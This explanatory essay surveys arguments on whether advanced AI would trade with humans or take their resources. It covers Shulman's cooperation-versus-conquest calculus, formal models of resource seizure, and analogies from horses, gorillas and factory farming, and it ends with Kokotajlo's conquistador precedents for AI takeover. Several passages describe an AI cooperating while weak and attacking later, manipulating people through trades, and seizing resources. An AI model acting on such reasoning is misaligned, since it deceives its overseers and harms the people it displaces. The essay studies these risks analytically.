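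Shulman was mainly interested in AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such AIs than the analysis of very powerful ones suggests. A weaker AI is less likely to win, so *p* in the formula is lower. It also has less motive to fight rather than cooperate, so it needs a higher chance of winning before it would fight. One reason it might need a higher chance is that it would struggle to run the world's power stations and factories without people. If that cut the value of winning from 100 to 50, the AI would need a 40 percent chance instead of 20.

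Shulman also suggested that if nobody could make AIs reliably safe, people could build AIs whose demands for resources would be easy to satisfy. An AI that wants one data center and little else might value cooperation at 99 and conquest at 100, and it would then need to be 99 percent sure of winning before attempting conquest. An AI that always wants another star's worth of energy would find anything humans could offer tiny by comparison. He also suggested that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially dangerous AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

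The value of cooperating therefore depends partly on people. If they plan to shut an AI down or change its goals, cooperation may be worth only 5 to it, and then even a weak AI has little to lose. Shulman's argument fits with Salib and Goldstein's later warning about a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, because weakness makes an AI more peaceful only if it would benefit from peace.

An AI with a 10 percent chance of winning this year and a 90 percent chance in five years could also cooperate now and attack later. Until then, its behavior would look the same as that of an AI that meant to cooperate forever.

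### Replacing the trading partner

The fullest early reply to the case for trade came in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. One of these proposals was Hanson's plan to protect people through shared law. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that anyone who expects AGIs to keep humans around for the gains from trade assumes that AGIs would have neither the will nor the opportunity to eliminate humans and create a better trading partner.

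An AI that robs the person in the hamburger example risks losing future trade with them. It loses nothing if it instead replaces them with a trading partner who offers better terms.

A human body runs on roughly 100 watts. If an AI worker can do the same job on 10 watts, the energy that supports one person could run ten such workers. Comparative advantage shows that an AI would gain more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but not that it would gain more by trading than by converting the person's resources into something more productive. Ricardo did not need to consider conversion in his example of trade between England and Portugal, because Portugal could not convert England's resources in this way.

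Sotala and Yampolskiy's example was that humans already eliminate species with low economic value to make room for more humans, as when they clear a forest to build homes. This supports only part of their argument, because the forest's animals were never trading partners. It shows that humans displace other species, but not that a trader will get rid of someone it trades with.

The Highland Clearances are a closer match. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many Scottish landlords legally removed their tenants and let the land to sheep farmers who paid more. The tenants were vulnerable because they did not own the land. A family that owned its farm could have stayed, however much more a sheep farmer offered. The replacement argument therefore applies most strongly to people who live on someone else's resources by permission. To displace owners, an AI would have to buy them out, cheat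 them or break the law.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses bees to argue the opposite. Bees may offer people a benefit that is not trivial to replace, which gives people an incentive to improve bees' welfare instead of destroying them. Humans might be in the same position with AGI. The essay adds that an AGI might spare or even cultivate humans merely because they could become useful one day.

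The bees show that a much less intelligent species can be hard to replace. But they are safe only as long as nobody invents a more efficient pollinator, and a superintelligence would be good at inventing such replacements. The argument about future usefulness has a different weakness. An AI could keep that option open by preserving a few thousand people, or only the information needed to make more, and use everyone else's land for something else.

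### Ruin by consent

Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that an AGI could harm people while respecting their property rights, for instance by manipulating them into bad decisions or selling them addictive substances. A sufficiently clever AGI might lead someone through a series of trades that left them with almost nothing. This danger applies directly to property owners such as Hanson's retirees.

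No single trade would have to look alarming. Someone who loses 5 percent of their remaining wealth in each of 50 bad deals ends up with less than 8 percent of what they started with, despite having agreed to every deal. Human law offers some protection against fraud and some dangerous products, but a court can only help if somebody notices the trick and can explain it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also worried that AGIs could change what people want more easily than people could change what AGIs want. They noted that mass media already make many people unhappy with their bodies by promoting rare body types as ideals. AGIs that understood psychology deeply might spread values that shifted more power to AGIs, and people who adopted those values might vote away their own protections.

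An obvious defense is to have trustworthy AIs that advise people and police the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed that any plan to fit AGIs into human society needs strong enforcement, and that humans alone could not provide it once AGIs held great power. But they concluded that it was better to work directly on building AGIs that reliably share human values, because knowing how to do that would already solve most of the problem. They also cited Anders Sandberg, who thought relying on legal and economic controls alone would be problematic but including them would make a broader strategy more robust. Sandberg's position seems more sensible, because such controls are worth having even if a capable AI could get around them.

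Their survey also raises a problem for the hope that a slow takeoff would give AIs a stake in human law. A slow takeoff would let many AGIs compete, and Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that the winners might be those least burdened with goals such as respecting human values.

### Horses that no longer earned their feed

Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrated replacement by machines with figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain's population of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. They plowed fields, hauled wagons and carriages short distances, and carried armies into battle. By 1924 the internal combustion engine had replaced so many that fewer than two million were left.

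Clark explains that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have kept their jobs, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed", let alone for breeding new horses to replace them.

Suppose a horse costs $10 a week to feed and stable, and raising its replacement adds $3 a week. While its plowing is worth $15 a week, the farmer keeps it and breeds more. If tractors push the price of the same plowing down to $12, the horse's work still covers its feed and stabling, so the farmer keeps it until it is old but does not replace it. At $6, keeping the horse would lose the farmer $4 a week, so the farmer sells it. The theorem of comparative advantage holds at all of these prices, but it does not guarantee that any work the horse can do will cover its subsistence cost.

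At the middle price, the number of horses can fall without anyone deciding to get rid of them, because each farmer chooses not to raise another foal.

The historian Matthew Lowenstein, of the Hoover Institution, later used a longer history of horses as a warning about AI. In his account, some people feared during the Industrial Revolution that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete. Railways took over long journeys, but at first so many more people were travelling that demand for short trips by horse more than made up for the loss. Railway companies also needed horses to move cars wherever there was no track.

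The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from a peak of more than 25 million in 1920 to roughly 3 million by 1970. Lowenstein places the turning point where machines could do almost everything a horse could, and do it better. From then on, economic growth no longer meant more work for horses. The change still took decades because it required trucks, combine harvesters and good roads to farms.

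This undermines the common argument that human jobs are safe because new technology has always created more work in the end. An observer in 1900 could have said the same about horses, and it would have been true of every technology up to then. People who warned that railways would displace horses were wrong for generations, but horses were eventually displaced.

Lowenstein stresses that nobody had to dislike horses for this to happen. People still keep quite a few as pets, but they aren't fond enough of horses to devote huge amounts of land to growing their feed forever. He expects AIs with goals of their own to face equally strong incentives not to leave humans enough resources, and argues that neither trade nor competition among AIs is likely to prevent this.

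The history of horses supports only part of that conclusion. Owners decided whether a horse ate and whether it bred, so the horse population followed the value of horses' work. Employers have no such control over people with savings or a farm. The horses are good evidence that work can become worth less than the worker's upkeep, but because they owned nothing, they aren't evidence about whether AIs would respect the property of people whose work had become worthless.

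According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a small number of horses survived because they remained useful, and others because their owners loved them. Humans would likewise survive only if they were useful to a superintelligence or it cared about them in particular. The supplement rules out usefulness, so human survival would depend on the superintelligence caring, unless Hanson is right that shared law could protect humans as property owners.

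### Are people more like horses or like farmers?

Some economists reply that horses were in an unusually bad position because engines were such close substitutes for them. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. On this account, if an engine could do the work of 100 horses in pulling a carriage, it could do the work of about 100 in plowing too, so horses had no task in which they could usefully specialize.

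AIs and people differ much more in what they are good at. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Extra AIs would then make people more productive, because each person who did economics would free AIs for programming. Research on wages suggests that even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between them when relative pay changes, is just under 2, while for perfect substitutes it would be infinite.

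The economists add that people can use new technology. A farmer whose crops sell for less can still prosper by driving a tractor, which a horse cannot do. People also own the machines. If AIs make their owners rich, they may spend the money on services that people provide, such as waiting tables. Hardly any of the wealth from mechanized farming was spent on services that horses could offer.

These differences are real, but imperfect substitution protects people less than it seems to. Unlike engines, horses could find their own food, heal from minor injuries, reproduce and follow a road with little steering. Most of their jobs disappeared anyway, because a buyer who wants a field plowed cares about the cost of plowing, not about how the engine compares with the horse at other tasks.

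Using the earlier figures, suppose an AI that runs on 10 watts does the work of two economists. Economics is its worst subject, so people have their comparative advantage there. An employer can still get one economist's work from the AI for 5 watts and will not pay a human more than that, although the human needs 100 watts to stay alive.

This calculation assumes that employers can rent as many AIs as they want at running cost. If chips are scarce, the rent will be higher. Suppose firms competing to use an AI for programming push its rent up to the equivalent of 1,000 watts. The AI work needed to replace an economist then costs 500 watts, and a human economist can earn a good living by charging slightly less. As factories make more chips, the rent falls towards 10 watts and the human's maximum pay falls towards 5 watts.

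So the dispute is mainly about how long AI workers will stay scarce, and less about how similar people and AIs are. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years. Copying an AI takes minutes once the hardware exists, although building the hardware and power stations takes much longer. Horses were in high demand while railways were spreading and engines could do only some of the horses' jobs, and people may have a similar period. Some of the economists' other points could still hold after that, especially the one about spending by human owners, but only if humans keep what they own.

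### A formal model of taking resources

By 2016 critics had many examples but no mathematical statement of when an AI would take resources from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) provided one in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to test Omohundro's claim against the views of writers such as Mark Waser and Frank Tipler. Waser thought intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade serve almost any goal, and Tipler thought resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

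Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the AI chooses an action for each region. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The AI assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

The proofs depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that may need resources at first but later returns them all and produces extra. Solar panels are their example, since they take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose the AI is indifferent to the region where humans live, and that a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that beats anything the AI could do without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the human region.

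Another theorem covers an AI that does care about the region. Let *u* be the best result it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and let Δ be the most that any change in the region could matter to it. If using those resources would raise the result elsewhere above *u* + Δ, every optimal plan still takes some of them. Mild concern for humans therefore would not stop such an AI from taking some of their resources if those resources were valuable enough.

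They illustrate the model with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. In the example below, each region has four bits and the goal covers only the AI's own region.

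| | Human region | AI's region | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0110 | 0000 | 0 |
| Best result if the AI leaves humans alone | 0110 | XX11 | 2 |
| Best result if it uses the human region | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |

If the AI leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two. If it burns the humans' bits instead, it can flip all four of its own. Here *u* is 2, so the AI would still take something from the humans unless the state of their region could make a difference of at least 2 points to it.

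Stronger concern does not necessarily help. An AI that highly valued 1s in the human region would flip bits there too, and 0110 might become 1111. If the humans wanted 0110, they would lose it either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an AI must care about something close to what humans want, not just about what happens to them.

Trade fits into the model more easily than the example suggests, because buying something from the people in a region is also an action that produces resources there. The theorems therefore show only that the AI will draw on the human region, not how. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their AI will trade and cooperate as long as this gains it more than force or other means would. They think it reasonable to expect this while the AI is not much more powerful than the whole human race. If it could gain far more by rearranging the human region in a way that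 humans could not prevent, it would do that instead, unless it had some incentive not to. Shulman's comparison leads to the same conclusion.

The model is also a reply to Tipler. Even if space contains far more energy than the Earth, an AI could use both. Someone who expects it to leave the Earth alone therefore has to argue that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than the AI would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought this implausible. They put the sunlight falling on a square meter of land at around 10 million joules a day, and the chemical energy in the living matter on an average square meter at around 100 million joules.

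By those two figures, burning everything alive on a piece of land would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunshine. A long-lived AI would therefore want the land much more than the creatures on it, so clearing a forest is a better comparison than slaughtering animals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model is simple. No real AI could compute the best of all possible plans, and the AI in the model stands outside the world it acts on. They also wrote that the model accounts for other powerful agents only by assuming that the AI can predict the results of its actions in regions that contain them. This last simplification matters most for Hanson's argument. If other AIs would punish an attack on human property, the attacker might lose more than it gained, and the theorems would then give it no reason to attack. The model doesn't determine whether other AIs would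 punish it.

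## 2014 to 2026: gorillas, habitat loss and factory farming

A comparison with gorillas has introduced far more people outside AI research to the worry that an AI would take resources than proofs have. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI researcher Stuart Russell soon used animals to make related points in popular books. The three did not all draw the same conclusions, and the way people have treated animals supports some of those conclusions much better than others.

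### What Bostrom, Harari and Russell inferred

Bostrom's gorilla comparison is about power. He argued that a modest advantage in general intelligence let humans develop language, technology and complex societies, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. If so, a more intelligent machine might end up in control. That would not necessarily mean humans would suffer or die out, since gorillas depend on people whether rangers guard them or poachers shoot them.

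People who repeated the comparison often added a forecast to it. In a piece carried by the public radio station WUNC (2014), the physicist Marcelo Gleiser took it to mean that gorillas survive through human goodwill. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom himself sometimes contrasts humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, who are close to annihilation. But he also saw an advantage humans have over gorillas, which the Oxford Martin School (2014) included in its announcement of the book. Humans make the first move and can choose what kind of AI to build, while gorillas had no say in how humans turned out.

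In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari advised anyone who wants to know how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to start with how people treat less intelligent animals. He admitted that the analogy is imperfect but called it the best one we can observe rather than imagine. In another passage, quoted in the blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017), he suggested that people have become interested in "so-called lower life forms" because humans may soon become one.

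This is a prediction about treatment, so it needs more evidence than Bostrom's point about power. A hostile review, Spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), asked why a superhuman race would purposely make humans obsolete, and attributed Harari's confidence to his being "an evangelical vegan". The question about motive is a good one, though Harari's diet has no bearing on whether he is right. His cyborgs would be descended from humans and might keep human habits, so Vinge's doubt about minds built from scratch applies less to them than to AIs.

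In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave the comparison its usual name, the "gorilla problem". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He pointed out that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow.

Russell expected people to give machines ordinary goals, such as profit or happy users, and to leave out something that matters. He did not expect the machines to be cruel or to want to rule the world. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The machine uses the air for its goal without any hostility to people, much as a farmer clears a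 forest to use the land.

Russell rejected the obvious answer, ending AI research, as neither desirable nor feasible. He concluded that researchers should work out exactly why better AI might be bad, and he argued that the danger comes from machines that pursue fixed, badly specified goals. He used the gorilla comparison only to introduce the problem. His argument that the problem is serious rests on how people specify goals, so it doesn't depend on how gorillas have fared.

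### What drives wild animals' decline

In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) screened more than 45,000 studies and used 163 that compared at least two causes of biodiversity loss. Changes in land and sea use were the largest cause, mainly because farming has spread and intensified. Direct exploitation, which includes fishing, hunting, logging and the wildlife trade, was second. Climate change and invasive species did significantly less damage than either.

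Overall, the gap between the top two causes, land use and exploitation, was too small to be statistically significant. Land use was clearly ahead on land, while exploitation came first in the oceans. Exploitation also ranked first in Africa and the Americas, though the differences between regions could be due to chance. Nearly 30 percent of the individual comparisons contradicted the overall ranking.

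It is broadly true that wild animals on land suffer mainly because people want the land, but this poorly describes what happens to tuna, or to elephants that poachers kill for their tusks. The categories also undercount displacement. Logging counts as exploitation because people want the trees, but animals living in those trees lose their homes just as they would if a farmer cleared them. *LIFE*, a 2025 paper on how changes in land cover affect extinctions, cites figures from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) in which agriculture threatens 70 percent of land vertebrate species and logging threatens 46 percent, with many species facing both.

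One widely quoted measure of the result is the weight of the world's mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts wild mammals at 5 percent of the total, humans at 36 percent, and livestock and pets at 59 percent. Wild land mammals make up only 2 percent of the total, about as much as all the world's dogs.

These shares exaggerate how much wildlife people have destroyed since industrialization. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises As Wildlife Recedes* puts today's wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, a fall of about 70 percent. Even if wild mammals had not declined, their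 share would have dropped from half to about 15 percent, because there are so many more people and cattle.

The historical estimates rest on limited data, and many of the losses happened long ago. Our World in Data cites an estimate that wild mammal biomass has fallen by about 85 percent over the last 100,000 years, a decline that began well before farming, as humans spread around the planet. The total weight of mammals, including humans and livestock, has grown several times over since 1850 because people added energy from fossil fuels and fertilizer. Humans used very little of this new wealth to make room for wild animals.

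WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022 in monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The index behind this figure averages proportional changes in populations, though people often misread it as the share of wild animals lost. If one population stayed at 1,000 while another fell from 100 to 7, the index would show a decline of about 74 percent, even though the total number of animals fell by only 8 percent. About half of the populations it tracks are stable or growing, so the average hides severe losses in some places and recoveries in others.

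### How the gorillas are doing

Gorillas show both recovery and decline. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Grauer's gorillas, a closely related subspecies in the Democratic Republic of Congo, have declined by about 60 percent over roughly the past 20 years, to fewer than 7,000.

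The mountain gorilla recovery is older, and probably smaller, than recent news suggests. In October 2026, allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) reported a rise from about 300 gorillas in 1990 to 1,063. But Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) traces the figure of 1,063 to censuses in 2015 and 2018. The starting figure probably covers only one of the two surviving populations. A new census has finished, and a Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that its preliminary data show further growth.

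The official said one reason for the increase is that communities near the parks receive part of the money tourists pay to see gorillas, which makes people there less likely to regard the animals as a threat. Rangers, vets and cooperation across borders have helped too. Goodwill is therefore only part of the explanation. The gorillas bring in money only if they are alive, in the forest and behaving roughly as gorillas do, so the interests of the tourism business mostly match theirs.

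Grauer's gorillas fared worse. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, a 2016 study, estimated that their numbers had fallen from about 16,900 before the civil war in the Democratic Republic of Congo to 3,800, though later surveys revised the second figure upward. The study also found that armed groups at mining camps had hunted gorillas and other animals for meat. Yet Senckenberg reports that gorilla numbers stayed fairly stable in two community-managed areas of the country.

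The difference in intelligence between people and gorillas is the same on both sides of the Congolese border. It explains why gorillas depend on people, but not why some populations grew while others collapsed, which depended on war, money and what local people stood to gain. The gorillas' history therefore supports Bostrom's claim about dependence, but is evidence against the view that the size of the difference is enough to predict the outcome.

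Some gorilla deaths have little to do with human choices. WWF's *Western lowland gorilla* cites estimates that Ebola killed about a third of wild gorillas in the early 2000s, and perhaps more than 90 percent of the gorillas and chimpanzees in one forest in Gabon.

Even the successful rescue of mountain gorillas is limited. The IUCN scores them at 25 percent recovered, where 100 percent means healthy populations across their original range, and warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. A human population that had lost most of its members and lived in two guarded parks might be safe from extinction, but few people would call that a good outcome.

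### Animals that people need

Farmed animals have the opposite problem. People want them so much that they breed them in enormous numbers. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year, over 70 billion of them chickens. Much rougher estimates put the number of farmed fish at around a hundred billion. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimated in 2019 that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms, as do about 99 percent of those in the United States. Its US estimate relies mainly on farm size, so it is only a rough guide to how the animals live.

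The most common of these animals is the broiler, a chicken bred for meat. A typical American broiler lives for about 47 days and weighs around 3 kilograms at slaughter, though chickens can live for five years or more. European Union law lets farms that meet certain conditions keep 39 kilograms of live chicken per square meter, and in some cases 42. At 2.5 kilograms per bird, the 39-kilogram limit allows between 15 and 16 birds per square meter, which gives each one slightly more room than a sheet of A4 paper.

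Breeding has also changed the chickens themselves. In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a 2005 commercial breed alongside one that breeders had left unchanged since 1957. On the same feed, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Toby Knowles and colleagues examined about 51,000 British broilers for a 2008 study and found that more than a quarter walked poorly at about 40 days old and about 3 percent could hardly walk. Farmers have to keep the parents of these birds hungry, because hens that eat freely become too heavy to breed well.

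A farmer can have a reason to harm chickens without disliking them. Suppose a shed holds 20,000 birds that earn 50 cents each, for a total of $10,000. If the farmer adds 5,000 more, the crowding makes every bird less healthy, and each earns only 45 cents. The total still rises to $11,250, so the farmer has a reason to add them. An individual bird's health matters to the farmer's income only as far as it affects that total.

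An animal's usefulness to people protects its welfare only to the extent that the use depends on that welfare. Chicken farmers lose money if too many birds die or stop growing, so they have a reason to prevent that, but birds can survive and grow in conditions far worse than a good life would require. Tourists will not pay to see a mountain gorilla in a small cage, whereas shoppers who buy chicken breast usually can't tell how the chicken lived.

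Factory farming is a serious problem for Butler's argument that machines would be kind to people because they needed them. People need chickens more than ever, which has kept chickens numerous but made life worse for most of them. Horses in 1900 were in danger because they were becoming less useful, but staying useful would not have guaranteed them good treatment.

If a superintelligence had no use for people, their situation would be closer to that of animals whose forest is cleared than to that of broiler chickens. The broiler comparison fits a period when AIs still need human labor but people have no control over the terms. It could fit Vinge's imagined artificial workers even better, because their owners could copy and redesign them much faster than anyone can breed chickens.

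### Laws that leave out most farm animals

Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, but in the United States these laws give the least protection to the animals that people use in the largest numbers. This weakens the case for treating such laws as evidence that a stronger side can restrain itself. The federal Animal Welfare Act of 1966 covers animals in laboratories, zoos and commercial breeding, but not those that farmers raise for food. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs and sheep insensible to pain before killing them. The Department of Agriculture does not apply the 1958 law to poultry, which make up well over nine in ten of the land animals that Americans slaughter.

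State cruelty laws could fill the gap, but most exempt customary farming practices. Someone who kept a dog for months in a crate too narrow to turn around in could be prosecuted, but a pig farmer who does this to a pregnant sow may be exempt because other pig farmers do it too. The exemption lets the industry set its own standard, since a practice becomes lawful once enough farms adopt it.

European law is stricter. EU treaties recognize animals as sentient beings. An EU ban on keeping hens in bare battery cages took effect in 2012, though larger cages with perches and nests remained legal. In 2021, after a petition with about 1.4 million signatures, the European Commission promised to propose a wider ban on cages by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline.

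### The snail darter and the dam

Wild species have had stronger legal protection, at least on paper. The best-known American test of that protection is *TVA v. Hill* (1978), which concerned the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, had almost finished the Tellico Dam, on which the government had spent more than $100 million. The dam would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat at the time. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibited federal agencies from destroying the critical habitat of an endangered species, and it had no exception for expensive projects.

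The Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". For a few months, the ruling protected a fish with no economic value from a powerful agency's project.

Congress then changed the law to create a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam was not worth even the cost of finishing it. Later that year Congress attached an exemption to a spending bill, and the TVA closed the gates in November. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and they later found more populations. The government took it off the list of threatened species in 2022.

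This case is good evidence that law can make a stronger party accept a large loss to spare a weaker one. It also shows that this protection can end if the weaker party has no vote in the legislature. The court faithfully enforced the statute protecting the fish, but the legislature could rewrite it. Hanson's retirees would face the same danger if AIs controlled the legislature, even if the judges were honest.

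### Cage rules in California

When asked directly in 2018, about 63 percent of California voters supported Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of eggs, pork and veal from animals confined too tightly, even if the farm is in another state. Hens must live without cages, and each breeding pig must have at least 24 square feet, up from about 14 in a typical crate but still a little less than the area of a double mattress. The measure does not cover chickens raised for meat.

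Pork producers sued because nearly all of the farms that had to change were outside California, which buys a lot of pork but raises very few pigs. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case by five votes to four. Since then, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to override state rules of this kind, and in July 2025 the Justice Department sued California, arguing that federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's rules on hens.

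The disputes have been about which humans get to make the rules. Pork producers complained about interference with interstate trade, and the Justice Department complained about the price of eggs. Voters cared about the pigs' interest in turning around, but that interest gave the pigs no legal claim of their own.

### Who enforces the rules

Animals cannot sue, vote or strike, so any rule that protects them needs humans willing to enforce it. Hiram Hill, a law student, and others could sue in the snail darter case because the Endangered Species Act lets ordinary citizens enforce it. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled five to two against the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group that had asked it to release an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo. The court held that the right to challenge unlawful detention belongs to humans.

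Farm animals also cannot report what happens to them. Much of what the public knows about factory farms comes from activists who filmed secretly while working there, and several states responded by making such filming a crime. Courts have struck down some of these laws, usually because they violated the activists' right to free speech.

Some people defend animals out of compassion, some want to keep a landscape or a species for their grandchildren, and some make a living from tourism. Businesses can also have a financial reason. A farmer who has already paid for cage-free barns loses money if rivals can go back to cages, and so has a reason to defend a ban on them.

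Together, those reasons can produce lasting protection, but all of them belong to the stronger side. Human groups without the vote have often had more leverage than animals, because they could stop working, testify, or make promises in exchange for rights. Animals' inability to bargain may explain much of their treatment, as some writers have argued since 2023. If so, that treatment is weaker evidence of how AIs would treat people, who could at least speak for themselves.

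### Has concern grown with wealth?

On a hopeful reading of this history, people treat animals better as they get richer and more secure, and there is evidence for this. In *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"*, the science writer Helen Pilcher (2026) reports that the number of wild tigers has risen by more than 70 percent in 15 years, that many African elephant populations are stable or growing, and that green sea turtles and Atlantic bluefin tuna are no longer listed as endangered. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* finds a moderate recent increase in marine mammals, although they remain about 70 percent below their level in the 1850s.

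Some farm animals have gained too. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from fewer than one in ten in 2010 to roughly four in ten by 2024, because of new laws and because companies responded to campaigns.

Wealth made more people care about animals, but it also let more people afford meat. People slaughtered about 6.6 billion chickens in 1961 and now slaughter more than 70 billion a year. Over the same period the human population grew from about 3 billion to about 8 billion, so the number of chickens slaughtered per person each year rose from roughly two to nine. The shift from beef to chicken also increased the number of animals killed, because it takes more than a hundred chickens to produce as much meat as one steer.

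The two trends are easier to reconcile if we consider how much people must give up to help animals. Someone in London who wants tigers to survive may pay nothing, or make a small donation. Villagers who live near the tigers bear most of the burden, which is why sharing tourist money with them matters so much. Someone who wants broilers to have twice the space has to pay more for chicken every week. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found that an AI with mild concern for a region would still take the region's resources if they were valuable enough, and human concern for animals has been limited in much the same way.

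An optimist can reply that a superintelligence might be so rich that sparing humans would take almost none of its resources, which would put people in the position of the tigers. But humans have also grown far richer since 1850, and the total mass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half since then. Wealth made it easier to set land aside, but it also gave people many more uses for the land.

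Factory farming may eventually end more because of cost than concern for animals. If companies learn to make meat without animals more cheaply than farmers can raise them, most farms will close, just as tractors ended most work for horses. That would spare billions of chickens a year from a short and painful life, but it would also leave very few chickens, because hardly anyone keeps them for their own sake.

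## 2020 to 2026: European conquest as a precedent

The peoples Europeans conquered could negotiate, sign treaties and change sides, which no animal can do, so their history is a closer comparison for humans facing stronger AIs than factory farming. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that an AI could take over the world from a weak starting position.

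Kokotajlo cited the conquistadors as counterexamples when replying to people who thought that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. On that view, an AI that started out in one laboratory would need godlike technology, or would have to grow much faster than everyone else for a long time.

Kokotajlo wrote only about whether a small group can seize power, which is a separate question from how it treats people afterwards. He said he called the conquerors successful only because they had achieved their goals. Trade optimists could accept his whole argument and still expect the winners to leave most property alone.

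### Three small forces

Kokotajlo took his figures from Wikipedia and warned readers that he was not a historian.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Indian Ocean ports |
| Start | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the end | Some Inca generals | Enemies of local rulers |
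| Epidemic | During the war | Before he arrived | Not a factor |

Cortés had no permission to conquer. He reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with the help of people who resented Aztec rule, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove him out, but he returned the next year with a huge army of allies. Pizarro, who had talked to Cortés beforehand, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting he had promised to attend in peace.

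Kokotajlo had never heard of the Portuguese commander Albuquerque when he began writing. He predicted that the period would contain a third story of this kind, and then found Albuquerque's. This partly answers the charge that he picked convenient cases, but he was still looking only for successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four made it back. Hernando de Soto spent years in what is now the American South with about 600 men and conquered nothing. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

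These failures don't refute Kokotajlo, because he claimed only that such conquests are occasionally possible. But they do suggest that a society is more vulnerable when one ruler gives the orders, because invaders can kidnap him. The Maya had many rulers, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

### How large was the lead?

Kokotajlo credited technology with much of the conquerors' success, but he thought their technological lead was modest. Their guns were slow to reload, and they fought mostly with swords. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, he added that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left.

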